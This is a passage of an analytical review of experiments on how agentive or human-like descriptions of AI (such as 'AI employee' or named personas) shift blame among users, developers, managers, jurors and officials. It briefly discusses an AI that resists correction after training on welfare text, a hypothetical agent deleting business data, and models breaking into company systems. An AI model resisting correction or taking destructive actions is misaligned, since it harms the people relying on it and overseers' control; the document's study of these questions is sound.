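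*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment based on this case, with 320 participants from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. They read about an artist who made a picture with software, the technologist who wrote the software, a curator who chose the picture for auction, and the crowd whose uploaded photographs went into it. The software was described either as ImageBrush, a tool that "executes simple commands", or as SARA, a deep neural network that "creatively plans and envisions new artworks". The picture either sold for $400,000 or led to a $400,000 fine for breaking copyright law.

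Participants rated how responsible each party was, including the software, on a seven-point scale. They then divided the award or the fine among the four humans. The table shows how many standard deviations the average moved when the software was SARA. These figures are calculated from the paper's test statistics and assume the two groups were equal in size.

| Party | Responsibility | Share of the award or fine |
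|---|---|---|
| Software | +0.29 | Not offered |
| Artist | −0.38 | −0.60 |
| Technologist | +0.35 | +0.49 |

These effects are small to moderate and were similar for awards and fines. The responsibility assigned to the curator and the crowd showed no clear change. The paper reports a p-value of 0.0004 for the software's responsibility, but the test statistic beside it gives about 0.01, so the evidence for that result is weaker than reported.

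The artist corresponds roughly to an agency that uses a system, and the technologist to the vendor. Describing the software as an agent therefore lowered the user's perceived responsibility, as Brookings would expect, but raised the developer's, the opposite of what Brookings warns about.

This experiment varied the facts of the story as well as the description of the software. In the ImageBrush version the artist "plans and envisions the artwork", while in the other version SARA does, with "minor help" from her. Someone who gives the artist less credit in the second version has correctly understood that she did less. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of human-like language from that of the software's more independent behaviour.

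### Nearly the same facts in different grammar

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) came closer to varying only the wording. In the study, 122 students read a story about Dr. A.I., a language model that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people who followed the advice went to hospital and one died. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure, while in the other, the recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." The students rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100.

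| Party | Dr. A.I. as agent | Dr. A.I. as instrument |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

The average responsibility ratings barely differ between versions, and the company's is slightly higher when the story makes the AI the agent, which should have lowered it. Petersen and Almor nevertheless conclude that agent wording leads everyone to hold the company less responsible. They base this on regressions that let the effect of wording vary with a student's experience with AI. In these regressions, students with little experience held the AI more responsible when the story made it the agent (p = 0.032), but more experienced students did not.

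The conclusion about the company is doubtful. Petersen and Almor say that agent wording lowered its responsibility at every level of experience, and most of all among experienced students. But the coefficients for wording and for its interaction with experience have opposite signs, so the effect shrinks or reverses as experience grows. The results may fit a different pattern, in which the wording raised the company's responsibility among novices and lowered it among more experienced students. Both patterns are uncertain because the study had 122 participants, half of whom rated their experience at 10 or below on the 100-point scale.

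Both versions of the story ended with families preparing to sue the company, which reminded every reader that the company could be held accountable. Hou and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on verbs that also asked who is responsible when AI causes harm, and they found moderate evidence that the choice of verb had no effect.

### Giving the software a hobby

Joo tested a much more anthropomorphic description. In one experiment, 163 people read about an AI that had wronged someone, for example by putting high-status staff first in line for vaccines. For some, the AI was named Tay and described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee, had a dog and loved *Star Wars*. The others read about an unnamed program. All participants then rated each party's fault from 1 to 7.

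In another experiment, 101 people read about an AI that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. One version called it Tony, a "fun-loving guy" who played the guitar, had "situational awareness" and could make "intentional decisions". This time participants had to divide 100% of the responsibility among the parties.

| Party | Fault (1–7), plain | Fault (1–7), persona | Share of 100%, plain | Share of 100%, persona |
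|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 5.8 | 10.2 |
| Programmer | 5.78 | 6.13 | 22.5 | 25.4 |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 29.5 | 23.2 |
| AI management team | Not asked | Not asked | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 11.2 | 11.1 |

In both experiments the persona raised the AI's blame. When people could rate each party freely, the company's and the programmer's blame also rose slightly, but not statistically significantly. The company's blame fell only when the shares had to add up to 100%. That result is fragile because Joo used one-tailed tests, and the usual two-tailed tests would give p-values of about 0.09 for both the rise in the AI's share and the fall in the company's.

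Even when it was described as having a name and a guitar, the AI received only a tenth of the responsibility. Hospitals and vendors are unlikely to include personal details such as a dog in a procurement document, so the ordinary words "learns" and "decides" probably have less effect than these personas did. The phrase "can make intentional decisions" is closer to real marketing, but Joo didn't test it separately from the guitar.

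Before these experiments, Joo had asked 180 people to divide responsibility in scenarios based on real incidents. For each extra point they gave the AI on a seven-point scale of how much mind it had, they assigned it 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company 3.0 points less. This result is only a correlation, as is a related one that Epstein and colleagues found in 127 people who had all read the same description of an art program. Those who saw the program as more human-like than the median participant did gave it an average responsibility of 4.75 out of 7, against 3.03 from the rest. They also held the technologist and the crowd more responsible, without holding the artist less responsible.

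### Changing the machine instead of the text

Human-like design can reduce how much people blame a machine. In *The Mind in the Machine* (2014), Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove a normal car, a second rode in a car that controlled its own steering and speed, and a third rode in the same car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice. For the second group, the experimenter read out much the same script that Iris spoke.

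People trusted the self-driving car named Iris more than the plain self-driving car, by 0.48 standard deviations on the overall measure. Most of the difference came from their heart rates and how startled they looked in a crash, since their stated trust didn't differ significantly. They also blamed Iris for the crash less than the plain self-driving car, by 0.44 standard deviations, but more than the normal car.

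Another driver caused the crash by pulling out and hitting them. Waytz and colleagues reason that people rarely blame a driver they consider competent for an accident that someone else caused. The result therefore doesn't show that people would forgive Iris for running a red light. It also doesn't show blame moving from a company to its machine, because the blame score combined the car, its engineers and its manufacturer. If anything, the voice lowered blame for the three together.

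Experiments have found the opposite when a robot fails at its own task. *Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* describes one experiment in which people blamed a human-like robot more than a machine-like one for a failure, and another in which a robot that behaved autonomously received more credit and more blame. An official needs to know who caused an accident before applying either the finding that anthropomorphism reduces blame or the finding that it increases blame.

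A system's role affects blame far more than the wording used to describe it. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) gave 300 adults without legal expertise one of three accounts of a legal decision that turned out badly. In the first, the AI searched documents for a human reviewer. In the second, it recommended a decision that the reviewer could inspect and reject. In the third, it did most of the analysis and the reviewer checked for obvious procedural errors. The reviewer's average responsibility rating fell from 5.56 out of 7 in the first account to 4.44 in the second and 3.87 in the third, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and 4.76.

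The three reviewers did different jobs, so the drop of nearly two standard deviations for the reviewer isn't a framing effect. But it suggests how "the AI decided" could mislead someone who knows little else about a case. She may imagine the third arrangement when the first is true, and then make a sensible judgment about the wrong arrangement. Stating in the report who checked what would make that mistake less likely.

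### Jurors, judges and who pays

Between 2024 and 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that gave mock jurors, judges or lawyers different descriptions of the same AI system. The closest studies of legal judgment varied other things.

The legal scholar Jeffrey Rachlinski reports an experiment in which 967 trial judges assigned more liability to a self-driving vehicle than to a human-driven one for an accident in identical circumstances. They also treated identical injuries as more serious when the self-driving vehicle had caused them. The experiment varied who was driving rather than how the vehicle was described, but the judges showed no sign of being more lenient toward manufacturers because a machine was driving.

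The best evidence on jurors comes from *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained 199 Americans in a simplified legal test of fault and gave each of them two cases involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam or an AI agent that deleted business data. The mock jurors divided fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the deployer (the company that put the system into service). Of the 190 who passed the comprehension checks on both cases, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case.

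That share measures perceived accountability, not enforceable accountability. An AI system isn't a legal person, so no one can sue it, and it has no money to pay damages. If a jury could assign 15% of the fault for a $100,000 loss to the software, no one would be liable for $15,000 of the victim's loss.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore told the jurors that the AI could not bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors had first divided the fault for a leaked manuscript identically, assigning 10% to its author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor who had used the AI, and 15% to the AI. Their second answers differed. The table applies those second answers to a loss of $100,000, under rules that reduce the author's compensation by her own share of fault and make each defendant pay only its own share.

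| Second answer | Author's share of fault | Deployer owes | Editor owes | Author receives if both pay | Author receives if the editor has no money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer takes all of the AI's share | 10% | $55,000 | $35,000 | $90,000 | $55,000 |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | $47,000 | $41,000 | $88,000 | $47,000 |
| Author and editor take it, and more | 25% | $30,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 | $30,000 |

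The three jurors agreed on everything, including how much to blame the machine, but the amount the deployer owes varies by $25,000. Where the law denies compensation to a victim who is even slightly at fault, the author would get nothing in any of the three cases.

Among the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the victim's or the user's share rose by more than a small rounding allowance in 71 once the AI was taken off the list. Much of this increase came from people raising everyone's share in proportion. In 26 of the 95 answers where the comparison was possible, the victim or the user received more than a proportional increase would have given them. Some of the change may also have come from jurors reconsidering their answers, since no group repeated the task with the AI still on the list.

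Jurors who found the AI systems they used in daily life more human-like gave the AI in the case only slightly more fault (correlations of 0.11 and 0.12). The facts of the case mattered more. Jurors blamed the AI in 37% to 40% of answers about the two cases where the researchers had made the deployer a cause of the harm, and in 10% to 16% of answers about the other two. The weak correlations don't rule out that the way an AI is described affects blame, because the researchers asked about AI in general and not about the system on trial.

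### Naming a cause without excusing anyone

Someone who says the software caused a harm may still expect its maker to pay, just as a driver can blame a faulty brake for a crash and then sue the carmaker. If so, a rise in blame on "the AI" is mostly harmless.

Studies that let people rate each party separately suggest that they can blame an AI more without blaming others less. In Joo's experiment, the persona increased blame on the AI without reducing anyone else's. The students in Petersen and Almor's study rated the company, the AI and the patients on scales that stop at 100, and the average ratings add up to about 163, so the students weren't dividing a fixed amount. Nguyen and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more.

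Joo's result is weaker evidence for the other side than it appears, partly because participants divided the blame into shares. If the AI's share rises by 4.4 points, the humans' shares must fall by 4.4 points in total, even if no one thinks better of them. This doesn't explain why the company's share fell by 6.3 points while the programmer's rose by 2.8, but with 101 participants those differences could easily be due to chance.

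The mock jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment gave both kinds of explanation. One assigned the AI 35% of the fault for deleting files but added that it could do so only if "the parameters from the deployer allow it to". Another assigned it 65% because it had acted "without checking with anyone first", and saw no reason to blame the company separately. The second juror did what Brookings fears, but the experiment doesn't show that a mental term was the cause.

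An article in the National Law Review predicts that jurors won't be satisfied with blaming an AI alone, since nobody can punish it. That is opinion, but the mock jurors' answers support it, as only two put all the fault on the AI. Once they knew that the AI couldn't bear fault, most of those who had blamed it did not increase the victim's or user's share of fault relative to the deployer's. Real verdicts also exclude the software, so jurors must choose among people and companies. An executive who reads in an internal report that "the AI made an error" doesn't have to make that choice, and can close the file without naming anyone.

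## Managers and executives

Companies increasingly describe AI agents to their staff as colleagues. Fortune (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 76% of executives said they saw such agents as more like coworkers. An executive who thinks this way may blame the agent for its mistakes and feel less need to check its work. In January 2026, researchers tested for this reaction by giving managers budgets and job descriptions with planted errors.

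### "Employee" as a job title for software

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 1,261 people who worked in human resources or finance at private companies, mostly in the United States. About a third were managers, 46% were directors or vice-presidents, and 20% were executives. Of all respondents, 31% said their company's leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said the company lists AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts.

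The paper illustrates such a listing with an invented accounts-payable agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and a monthly performance review. It matches invoices to orders, drafts a memo about any discrepancy and schedules routine payments, but a human manager must approve each payment. The company's protection against a wrong payment therefore depends on how carefully that manager reads the memo.

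Calling software an "employee" describes its role, including who supervises it and who checks its work, without claiming that it thinks. But the employees people know all have minds, so the label is close to a mind metaphor. Under Gentner's rules, a reader should carry over relations such as supervising someone and holding them responsible for their work, which bear directly on risk. The experiment doesn't show how managers react to "learns", "understands" or "neural".

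### ALEX-3 and the flawed budgets

About a week after the survey, the researchers invited the same people to review five documents in 20 minutes. HR managers received job descriptions and finance managers received budgets. Everyone in a field saw the same documents, but the researchers randomly varied the introduction. The introductions for finance managers differed as follows.

| | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
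|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted the budgets | "You used an AI tool" | ALEX-3, "your AI employee" | Alex, "your employee" |
| Experience | You recently started using it | On your team for six months | On your team for six months, after a similar job elsewhere |
| Place in the company | None given | Your direct report, on the department's chart | Your direct report, on the department's chart |

The tool and employee versions differ in more than the label. In the tool version, the manager produced the drafts herself, with software she had only just started using. In the employee version, ALEX-3 produced them after six months in the job. A manager can reasonably feel less responsible for a draft she didn't make and check a new tool more carefully than one that has been in use for six months. Epstein and colleagues' experiment on AI art had the same weakness.

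The main measure of review quality was the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of a manager's flags that mark real errors, and recall is the share of the real errors that she flags. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Managers who read about an AI tool caught only about 41% of the errors in a budget, and their F1 scores averaged 0.48. A manager would score about the same if she flagged six items in a budget with ten errors and was right about four of them. Her precision would be 4/6, her recall 4/10, and her F1 score 0.5.

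The researchers also asked participants whether they wanted someone else to review the documents. Nearly everyone did when asking carried no penalty, so a second version of the question put tickets at stake. Participants who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more. Finally, participants divided 100 points of accountability for the documents among themselves, their team, the company's leadership and the AI system.

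### No effect on managers as a whole

Across the 813 people analyzed, calling the AI an employee instead of a tool made no statistically significant difference to any main outcome. The F1 score was 0.3 points lower on a 100-point scale. The 95% interval, calculated from the paper's standard error, runs from a loss of 4.0 points to a gain of 3.4, so a large average loss of accuracy is unlikely.

Some participants may have missed the manipulation. Only about 76% of those who read about a tool could later say who had drafted the documents, compared with about 89% of those who read about ALEX-3. Such inattention tends to shrink any difference between groups, but it also occurs among real managers, who skim cover notes too.

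The label didn't make managers more eager to adopt AI tools either; the share who wanted them changed by less than two percentage points, from 89%. But managers who had read about ALEX-3 were 11 points more likely to say they would be comfortable managing an AI employee.

### Managers whose companies already list AI agents

The results look different for managers who said in the survey that their company lists AI agents on its organization chart. The table gives the paper's estimates of what changed when the AI was described as an employee instead of a tool.

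| Outcome | Change, all managers | Average with "AI tool", companies that list agents | Change, companies that list agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score, out of 100 | −0.3 | 44 | −6.9 |
| Share of errors caught | −0.3 points | 37% | −7.1 points |
| Asked for further review, at a price | +2.2 points | 50% | +22.1 points |
| Accountability put on the manager | −1.5 points | 51% | −9.3 points |
| Accountability put on the AI | +3.1 points | 19% | +8.4 points |

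Out of 100 planted errors, these managers would catch 37 when the work is attributed to a tool and 30 when the same work is attributed to ALEX-3. Wiles and colleagues argue that the label changes behaviour only where it is credible. "Your AI employee" is an odd phrase in a survey for managers whose company has no AI on its org chart, but if the company has hired a "Kevin" or an "Orion", it describes something they already deal with. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass quotes a manager whose colleagues respond to errors by asking why Kevin made a mistake.

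The extra requests for review are harder to judge than the missed errors. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), one of the researchers, as saying that people were "passing the buck" and making work for others. But under the ticket rule, someone who has caught fewer than half of the errors is right to ask for help. Wiles and colleagues scored each decision by this rule, and the employee label raised the share of correct decisions by about 17 percentage points in companies that list agents.

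A second reviewer could make up for the loss. Suppose this person catches 37% of the remaining errors. With the tool label, the manager misses 63 errors in 100 and asks for a review half the time, so about 51 remain on average. With the employee label, she misses 70 but asks for a review 72% of the time, which also leaves about 51, so the company does more work for the same quality. This estimate is optimistic, because the errors a first reader misses are usually the harder ones, and a second reader may also assume that checking is someone else's job.

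The label may have changed who managers thought should answer for mistakes more than how many mistakes they expected. Managers who read about ALEX-3 were no more confident in signing off the documents. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles says that managers don't necessarily think the work is good, but feel that checking it is "already not my job". Perceived accountability here differs from enforceable accountability, because the company can discipline the manager but not ALEX-3. The researchers didn't ask how many errors managers expected to find, so they can't rule out a change in expected reliability.

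### How much weight the subgroup can bear

The March 2026 draft doesn't give the size of the subgroup. If it made up 23% of the 813 participants, as it did in the survey, it had about 190 people, or a little over 60 for each introduction. The accuracy results come from fewer people, because 100 of the 813 submitted no reviewed documents. Executives made up 16% of the survey respondents whose companies list agents, which suggests that only about ten executives reviewed work by ALEX-3. The finding is therefore mostly about managers and directors.

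The paper's charts show 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones and so exclude zero more easily. Its central claim is that the label had a different effect in companies that list agents than in those that don't. The 90% and 95% intervals for that difference, in points, can both be calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome | Difference in effect | 90% interval | 95% interval |
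|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | −8.4 | −14.8 to −2.0 | −16.0 to −0.8 |
| Asked for further review | +25.1 | +10.8 to +39.4 | +8.0 to +42.2 |
| Accountability on the manager | −9.8 | −18.5 to −1.2 | −20.1 to +0.4 |
| Accountability on the AI | +6.7 | +0.5 to +13.0 | −0.7 to +14.2 |

The evidence for the rise in requests for review is fairly strong. The drop in accuracy is only just statistically significant, and the two shifts in accountability fall just short of significance.

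The shifts in accountability are also probably smaller than the paper reports. To gain precision, its regression assumes that listing agents on the company chart has the same effect on managers who read about a tool as on those who read about the human Alex. That assumption is wrong for accountability, because people who read about Alex assigned essentially none to an AI system, wherever they worked, while people who read about a tool assigned it 19% in companies that list agents and 12% elsewhere. A direct comparison of ALEX-3 with the tool in companies that list agents, estimated from the published averages, shows accountability falling by roughly 5 points for the manager and rising by 5 or 6 for the AI, instead of 9 and 8. The drop in the F1 score becomes about 5 points and the rise in requests about 19. These are approximations, but they suggest that about half of the reported shift away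 from the manager comes from the regression's assumption.

It is unclear whether the researchers planned this split before they saw the results. Wiles and colleagues write that they registered their outcomes in advance, but they don't say that they registered the split. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the public summary of the registration, lists the three introductions and the outcomes but doesn't mention organisational charts. The split is more credible because the researchers asked about charts before the experiment and had a theory of why charts should matter.

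They also split the sample by daily AI use, industry and company size, and report that none of these splits reproduced the pattern. But in companies with up to 1,000 employees, the employee label shifted 5.5 points of accountability onto the AI with no loss of accuracy, a clearer result than the one for charts. Company size doesn't explain the main finding, because large companies are more likely to list agents. The result does show that dividing a sample in several ways will turn up unexpected effects. The paper's comparison with the human employee adds no independent evidence, because it is the same regression with a different baseline and gives identical figures for the difference between companies.

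Even if the subgroup effect is real, putting an agent on the chart may not cause it. The researchers randomised the introduction, but companies chose for themselves whether to list agents. Those that did were larger and used AI more, and their managers in the sample were more junior (43% held the lowest of the three ranks, against 30% at the other companies). Perhaps these managers had worked with AI agents whose output someone else was responsible for checking. An executive who adds an agent to the chart therefore can't assume that her staff will behave like these managers.

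### How the finding reached executives

Most executives will learn of this study through the press or consultants, and several accounts omit who the effect applied to. Krass and HCAMag limit it to companies with AI on their organisation charts. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises the researchers' article in *Harvard Business Review*, reports only that "managers" identified 18% fewer errors. O'Donnell (2026), in *AI agents are not your "coworkers"*, repeats the figure for people in general. For managers in general, the study's March draft found that the share of errors caught fell by 0.3 percentage points from 41%, a relative drop of less than 1%. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues describe the harms in a summary for BCG's research institute, but give no numbers and do not mention the subgroup.

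The 16% in other accounts is the relative fall in the F1 score, which dropped 6.9 points from 44. The draft calls this a fall in "error catching", though F1 also depends on false alarms. The share of errors caught fell 7.1 points from 37%, a relative drop of about 19%. The 18% probably comes from a slightly different analysis of errors caught, but none of the accounts explains it. HCAMag reports 16% from the July 2026 version, newly subtitled *Evidence on Delegation and Oversight*, so the later paper seems to have kept the F1 figure.

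Rogelberg adds that people who read about the AI employee worried 7% more about their jobs and had 10% less trust in how their company would use AI. In the March draft, however, the experiment had no detectable effect on job worries. In the draft's survey, managers whose leaders present AI as a teammate reported more worry and less trust, but this is a correlation, and leaders who talk this way may also be the ones planning to cut jobs.

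### When the AI is a "teammate"

Wiles and colleagues measured what managers did but did not ask what they thought ALEX-3 was. Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026), in *What's in a Name*, measured such beliefs by asking how much people thought an AI had agency, such as planning and setting goals, and conscious experience, such as feeling emotions.

The research began with a survey of 751 American employees who used AI at work at least weekly, about four in ten of them in middle or upper management. Those who saw their AI as a teammate attributed more of a mind to it. The more agency people saw in the AI, the more useful they found it and the more they trusted its competence. As with the metaphors that Cheng and colleagues collected, the survey can't show which belief came first.

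Two experiments with undergraduates then varied the label. In one, 485 students imagined a human or an AI joining their team as either a "teammate" or "support". Students rated the AI's agency at 4.68 out of 7 when it was called a teammate and 4.35 when it was called support, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). The label did not clearly change how conscious the AI seemed or how students saw a human newcomer.

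In the other experiment, 505 students read about an AI described as either a "teammate" or a "tool". Those who read "teammate" attributed more agency and conscious experience to the AI. Students who saw more agency found the AI more useful, and the researchers estimate that the label added 0.10 points to perceived usefulness by increasing perceived agency. But among students who attributed the same degree of mind to the AI, those who read "teammate" rated it 0.27 points less useful. Similarly, the label raised willingness to work with the AI by an estimated 0.13 points through perceived agency, but lowered it by 0.35 points at the same degree of perceived mind.

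Harris-Watson and colleagues suggest that the loss may come from a sense of threat, though they didn't measure threat. The split between gain and loss is also uncertain, because they randomised the label but not how much of a mind students saw in the AI. The experiment does support the idea that a role label can make people see more of a mind in an AI without making them keener to use it. An executive who calls the software a teammate to encourage its use may therefore see no increase, and the managers' unchanged interest in adoption also suggests this. Neither experiment measured perceived risk or gave students any work to check.

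### Facts about performance and jobs

Knowing how much plain information sways managers and executives helps in judging how much a label matters. Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning studied 199 founders of North American technology startups in *Delegating to AI*, a Harvard Business School working paper of June 2026. According to a summary by Buteau, they first asked the founders what share of customer-service questions AI could answer as well as a skilled person. The founders then estimated how likely they were to delegate this work, giving average answers of 42% for a human, 74% for a human working with AI, and 39% for AI alone.

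The researchers then randomly showed each founder either optimistic or pessimistic information about how AI performs in customer service. Compared with the pessimistic version, the optimistic one raised founders' estimates of AI's performance by about 5 points and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about 4. Founders with similar estimates still differed widely in what they would delegate, and the revised estimates explained less than half of these differences.

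These statements addressed what a risk judgment should depend on, yet they moved decisions by only a few points. A word that hints at competence would probably have less effect, unless it also changed something besides the estimate, such as who feels obliged to check. The comparison is loose because founders of AI-heavy startups have unusually firm views and nobody tested a metaphor on them.

Information about jobs has a larger effect. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* reports a pre-registered experiment in which 2,000 American and British managers watched a video about AI's benefits for productivity, its potential to replace workers, or an unrelated subject. The video about replacing workers reduced managers' intention to adopt AI and argue for it by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, whereas ALEX-3 left interest in adoption almost unchanged. Hou and colleagues found a similar contrast,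 with readers reacting to a packet about AI's dangers but not to a change of verbs.

Colaiacovo and Koning's survey also gives a reason to be careful with Wiles and colleagues' subgroup. Founders who had formally built AI into their company's workflows estimated that they would need 91% more employees without it, compared with 24% for founders whose staff used it informally. If companies that list agents on their organization charts also rely on them this much more than other companies do, their managers differ from other managers in far more than the vocabulary they hear.

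### What AI company leaders say AI is

Executives at AI companies write descriptions of AI as well as read them, and can face securities or consumer cases if they exaggerate. Some also link the risks of AI to their view of what it is. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026) reported that the company is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026), he has called protecting their welfare "very dangerous", saying that a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control.

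Neither position is evidence of a framing effect. Both companies know how their systems work, and their leaders may choose words to fit conclusions they have already reached, or to suit the products they sell.

Suleyman's warning doesn't depend on his view of consciousness. A model trained on text about its own welfare might resist correction whether or not it feels anything, and feeling something wouldn't necessarily make it resist. Researchers could test the warning by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes such text, then comparing how often each disobeys an instruction to stop.

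## Legislators and regulators

A legislator who misreads "learns" can write the mistake into rules for a whole industry, while a manager who misreads it may approve a bad budget. Legislators also work with lawyers and committees over months of drafting, so other people have a chance to correct them. The best-known experiments on officials varied an AI system's advice or how a message framed AI as an issue, but none varied whether the system was described as one that "learns" or "understands". Most of the evidence about mental terms therefore comes from the texts that officials read and write.

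### Experiments on officials

In a 2026 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Zhong and Xu tested how 322 Chinese emergency officials reacted to recommendations from an AI system. They varied whether the recommendation matched the officials' way of reasoning and whether it showed empathy, and each official saw one of the four combinations. A match in reasoning strongly increased adoption of the advice, and empathy had a weaker effect of its own.

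Zhong and Xu think matching advice works because it gives officials a rationale they can defend, which makes them less worried about liability. If an AI system cites the river level and the forecast when it advises evacuating a riverside district, and the flood never comes, the official who ordered the evacuation can repeat those reasons to an inquiry. Saying that the system seemed to care about the residents, or that it understands floods, would be a weak defence. An official who expects to explain her decision later may therefore pay less attention to such descriptions than a survey participant does. But preferring advice she can defend could also mislead her, since advice can follow her reasoning closely and still be wrong.

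This experiment varied the system's advice, so it tested anthropomorphic design. It doesn't show how the same officials would react to a briefing that called the system "neural".

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a field experiment on state legislators in the United States. In late 2021 the researchers and a non-partisan think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 legislators, inviting them to a webinar on AI. Each legislator received one of six messages at random. Some messages contained a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after the police used facial recognition. Others contained neutral facts and a fact sheet, and a control message only introduced the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the story or fact sheet, registered for the webinar, or attended.

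Stories raised engagement by 30% over the control message. If 100 in every 1,000 legislators had responded to the control, about 130 would have responded to a story. Expert information did about as well as stories. Messages about economic competition and messages about social harm did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party. Legislators engaged more if their legislature had more staff and resources, or if their state had no AI law yet.

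Stories and facts worked equally well in Schiff and Schiff's experiment. Both may have beaten the control simply because they gave legislators something about AI to read, though Schiff and Schiff conclude that nobody should underestimate the power of stories. Clicks are also weak evidence of how reliable a legislator thinks an AI system is, and an aide may have clicked instead of the legislator.

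A direct test of mental terms would describe the same system to two groups of officials, using those terms with only one group, then ask both how many errors they expect and who should be held responsible for them. There may be no published test of this kind. One obstacle is recruiting enough officials. Sopory and Dillard found an average correlation of about 0.07 between metaphorical wording and attitudes. A study with two equal groups would need about 1,600 people, five times as many as Zhong and Xu recruited, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. Researchers could reach that number by writing to every state legislator again, but only if more than a fifth of them responded.

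### Where a metaphor can enter policy

In LawAI's review of AI metaphors, Matthijs Maas describes five stages at which a metaphor can affect what governments do about a technology. The examples in the table come from the review.

| Stage | Example of a metaphor or frame at work |
|---|---|
| Inventing the technology | Calling electric cars "computers on wheels" helped keep engineers interested after General Motors cancelled its model |
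| Studying its effects | Comparing software code to legal text drew legal scholars into studying code |
| Setting the agenda | Graphic accounts of injuries helped campaigns to ban blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines |
| Framing the policy | Calling AI a "product" suggests product-safety rules, which can miss risks that arise during development |
| Writing and applying law | Lawyers compare autonomous weapons to ordinary weapons, soldiers, child soldiers or animals, with different legal results |

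Scholars chose these cases because a metaphor seemed to matter in them, so the cases can't show how often a metaphor makes no difference. The campaigns against weapons are a partial exception, because campaigners also used graphic accounts of injuries against "killer robots", and according to the review this worked less well.

Maas also lists 55 analogies for AI and the issues each brings to policymakers' attention. Some of the analogies lead directly to a branch of law. An official who regards AI as ordinary information technology will think of procurement procedures and product safety, and one who regards it as a legal entity will think of giving it some form of legal personhood. The entries for "brain" and "mind" don't suggest a rule that an official could adopt. The first mentions only concepts from neuroscience and the risk that people ascribe human traits to AI, and the second mentions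 philosophy, psychology, consciousness and sentience.

Unlike "beast" and "virus" in the crime experiments, "brain" doesn't suggest a remedy. An official who thinks of a claims system as a brain still has to decide whether to license it, test it or leave it alone. If brain terms affect regulation, they probably do so by changing what officials believe the system can do. Words such as "agent" and "autonomous" are more likely to suggest a legal response, because the law already has rules about people who act for others or on their own initiative.

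Some evidence suggests that officials prefer to describe AI in human terms. In a study cited by the review, Krafft and colleagues found that AI researchers more often define AI by its technical functions, while policymakers more often use definitions that mention human-like performance. They suggest that such definitions might direct policy towards future threats, but they did not test whether the definitions affected what anyone did. Policymakers may also have a practical reason to define AI this way, because a law that refers to what a system can do will outlast one that names this year's techniques. Attention to future threats is not necessarily a mistake either. By 2026, models had broken into real companies' systems, which was still a future threat when Krafft and colleagues wrote.

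### What lawyers read about neural networks

Many officials are lawyers or take advice from lawyers, so it matters how legal writing explains AI. In a 2022 article for The Conversation, the legal scholar Tomas Fitzgerald described his study of every use of the term "neural network" in a set of Australian law journals from 2015 to 2021. He found the term in nearly 50 papers, most of which tried to explain it. Two-thirds of the explanations referred to the mind or to biological neurons, and the great majority of those suggested that AI systems actually replicate the workings of human minds or brains. Only three papers discussed the mathematics beyond a general mention of statistics, two used a diagram, and none included a formula or code.

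Mentioning neurons is not in itself an error, because biological neurons did inspire the design. But Fitzgerald found that a large share of the explanations falsely claim that a network replicates a brain. His search somewhat favoured such claims, since a writer who uses the term "neural network" has a reason to explain the word "neural", while one who uses "statistical model" doesn't. Legal academics wrote the papers, so the two-thirds figure describes what they wrote and not what officials believed after reading it. Fitzgerald argues that brain metaphors are misleading policymakers and judges, but his main example is a single court ruling on whether an AI can be an inventor, which a higher court overturned.

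Two other Australian texts suggest that "learning" may be more misleading than "neural". The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *What is artificial intelligence?*, part of an official law reform paper, quotes an accurate description of deep learning as "loosely based on the information-processing architecture of the brain". The paper also says that machine-learning systems can improve their performance, "learning" over time from experience and feedback on earlier responses, and gives social media algorithms as an example. This is true of systems whose makers keep updating them, but most AI products have fixed weights while in use.

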